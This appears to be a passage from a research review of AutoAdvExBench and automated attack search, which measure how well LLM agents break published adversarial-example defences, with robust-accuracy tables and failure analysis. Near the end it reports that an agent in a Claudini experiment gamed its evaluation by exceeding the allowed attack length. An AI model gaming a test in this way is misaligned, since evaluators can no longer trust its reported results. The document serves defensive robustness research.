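Trying every combination on every image would take too long, so the tool first picks the modified network that is easiest to attack. It then tries 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, the best 16 on 200, and the best four on 400. This takes 11,200 single-image attacks, compared with 640,000 for running all 64 candidates on a full test set of 10,000 images. The tool adds the best attack to its sequence and repeats the search on the images that are still classified correctly, until it has three attacks.

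Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defences. The tool lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack on ten of them. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong, but the tool's attacks were typically twice as fast. The largest gain was on a defence that detects and rejects suspicious images. Its robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under a sequence of three attacks the tool discovered, and 26.87% under a sequence of eight. The best attack that people had designed for this defence left 31.6%.

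The search gained almost nothing on the leading adversarially trained networks. It didn't help against feature scattering either, leaving 37.11% accuracy, compared with 36.74% for AutoAttack in the same study. This makes the earlier estimate of about 37% more credible, although the two tools share many components.

The search missed some attacks because they were too slow for its usual time limit. One adversarially trained network with k-Winners-Take-All had 63.56% accuracy under the attacks found within that limit. When Yao and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per image, the search found an attack that reduced accuracy to 17.70% but took 38 hours to run.

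The tool can only combine components that people have given it, and it has access only to the finished network, not its training procedure. This matters for FPCC because the class patterns play no part in the network's predictions, so someone would have to add the attack on the patterns by hand. Even without that attack, the search could try targeted losses that don't depend on the scale of the logits, which would be a better test than the published one.

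### How AutoAdvExBench works

A language model that can read a paper and write code is not limited to a fixed list of components. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on the 2020 study, helped build *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents based on such models can attack published defences.

The AutoAdvExBench team started from 612,495 papers posted online over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000, and the language model GPT-4o reduced those to 1,652 that might describe a defence. The team then selected by hand 211 papers that had public code and differed enough from one another. The code for most of these still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The final set contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers.

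The benchmark also includes 24 published defences from Carlini and Kurakin's 2020 self-study course, rewritten to be as short and clear as possible. Comparing results on these with results on the other defences shows how much of the difficulty comes from the code.

For each defence, the agent gets the paper, the source code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It must return altered copies of those images within the perturbation budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It may use any method and unlimited computation. The main result is the robust accuracy of each defence. To give a single score, the benchmark counts an attack as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

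This threshold makes a score of 100% practically impossible, because some of the defences are robust. The benchmark's TRADES network classifies 85.4% of the clean images correctly, so a successful attack must reduce its accuracy below 42.7%. AutoAttack reduced the published TRADES network's accuracy only to 53.08%, so even an excellent attack on this defence would count as a failure.

### First results

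Three language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke none of the defences when they had to write a whole attack at once, even with eight attempts each. When they could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, they broke three defences between them.

*AutoAdvExBench* then introduces an agent that works in four steps. It rewrites the defence as a function from pixel values to class probabilities, makes that function differentiable, tests the gradient with one-step FGSM, and extends the attack to PGD. The table gives the share of defences that this agent broke with two language models, along with two results from the paper's July 2025 conference version.

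| Attacker | Research code | Teaching versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 (conference version) | 30% | 79% |
| Ensemble of agents (conference version) | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Success on the teaching versions is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will do on research code.

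### Why research code was harder

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a usable gradient. Many defences process the image in ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into a differentiable function, and the relevant part may be hidden among a thousand unrelated lines.

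Old software was another obstacle. Sixteen defences used the first version of TensorFlow, a neural network library, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors.

The other failures had more to do with the attack. On one defence, the agent replaced a difficult step with a made-up gradient that just returned the sum of the pixel values. On others, the gradient existed but did not lead to adversarial examples. The agent never found the right fix for these, and finding such fixes is the main skill in designing adaptive attacks.

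Knowledge of the literature seems to have mattered less. Giving an agent the paper that described a defence did not help, and giving it a paper that had already broken the defence made no significant difference. Agents may have seen some of these attacks in their training data, but they seem to have gained little from this, since their scores were low.

### How the feature-consistency defences fared

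The public website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* has logs of the agents' attempts, sorted by defence and language model. The paper lists the accuracy remaining after each attempt. The benchmark includes four of the defences discussed in earlier sections, and the table compares the best agent from the first version with the strongest earlier attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy in the benchmark | Best agent | Strongest earlier attack |
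|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss (MMC) | 94.0% | no result | 0.00% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 52.6% | no result | 0.1% (at 16/255) |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 57.2% | 53.08% |

The agents came close to the earlier result only on TRADES, where ordinary PGD works well. They made no progress on MMC, although AutoAttack breaks it without adaptation. Old software may be the reason, since the code for MMC and logit pairing dates from the time of TensorFlow 1. The lack of any result on logit pairing is more striking because its entry has the same name as the code that Engstrom and colleagues published with their attack.

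The benchmark also includes *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, a 2021 defence based on the distribution of latent features. The best agent reduced the defence's accuracy from 91.3% to 64.4%, which did not count as a successful attack. The prototype loss, feature scattering and FPCC are not in the benchmark. FPCC was ineligible because it has no public code.

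The real implementations include six of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented by hand in 2020. In early 2025, agents were well behind these experts and broke only two of the six. The two were k-Winners-Take-All and mixup inference, which averages predictions over blends of the input with other images.

An agent's failure to break a defence is not evidence that the defence works. AutoAdvExBench also warns against treating a success as a final verdict, because the benchmark may use poor settings or simplified versions of some defences. A success shows that the attacked network is not robust, but the defence's designers may have a better one.

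### Newer agents on similar tasks

The newest AutoAdvExBench score found in a search is the 37% from July 2025. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still cites the first version's figures and ranks the gap between teaching versions and real code second among five open problems. The scores probably understate what current agents can do, because they come from language models that are now well over a year old.

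Results on related tasks support this. *ExploitGym* tests whether agents can turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and the V8 JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120, and companies have released stronger models since. The task is different, but it also requires an agent to understand large amounts of code that nobody simplified for it.

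*ARMOR++* (2026) uses a language model to tune and mix attack components against deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that try to recognise AI-generated or manipulated images. The language model adjusts the attack while it is running, whereas most earlier agents designed a fixed algorithm in advance. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also designed algorithms for attacking language models, and that these work better than any of the more than 30 human-made methods they were compared with.

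Those algorithms mostly combined existing methods in new ways, with better settings. The attacker did not need a fundamentally new idea, as was also the case with the thirteen defences of 2020.

### Testing a defence before publication

In the first AutoAdvExBench experiments, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. Even if a thorough test cost a hundred times as much, designers could afford to run one before submitting a paper. They would also avoid many of the problems that stopped the agents, since they have the trained network and know how to run their own code. Reviewers could repeat the test if the submission included the trained network and instructions for running the code.

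FPCC would be a relatively easy case for an agent. The trained network is deterministic and has no extra processing step, so the agent could compute gradients from the start and focus on the attack itself.

Testing the agent on MMC and the prototype loss first would be especially important, because the early agents failed even against defences known to be broken.

A separate program should compare every successful adversarial image with the original to check that the change is within the perturbation budget. The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere exceeded its budget because of a human mistake, and agents may exceed theirs on purpose. In one *Claudini* experiment, an agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the evaluation, for example by making its attack longer than the rules allowed.

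Some quick automatic checks would be unsuitable for this family of defences. The toolkit that Talluri describes includes a score based on how well the classes are separated in feature space. The score is about 30 times faster to compute than an attack, and it ranks networks from RobustBench in largely the same order as AutoAttack does. But MMC and the prototype loss train a network to separate the classes, so a network trained with either could score well with almost no robustness.

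*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to survive agent-designed attacks before anyone believes its robustness claims. For FPCC, which is already published, an agent could also do some of the retraining that an outside test would require.
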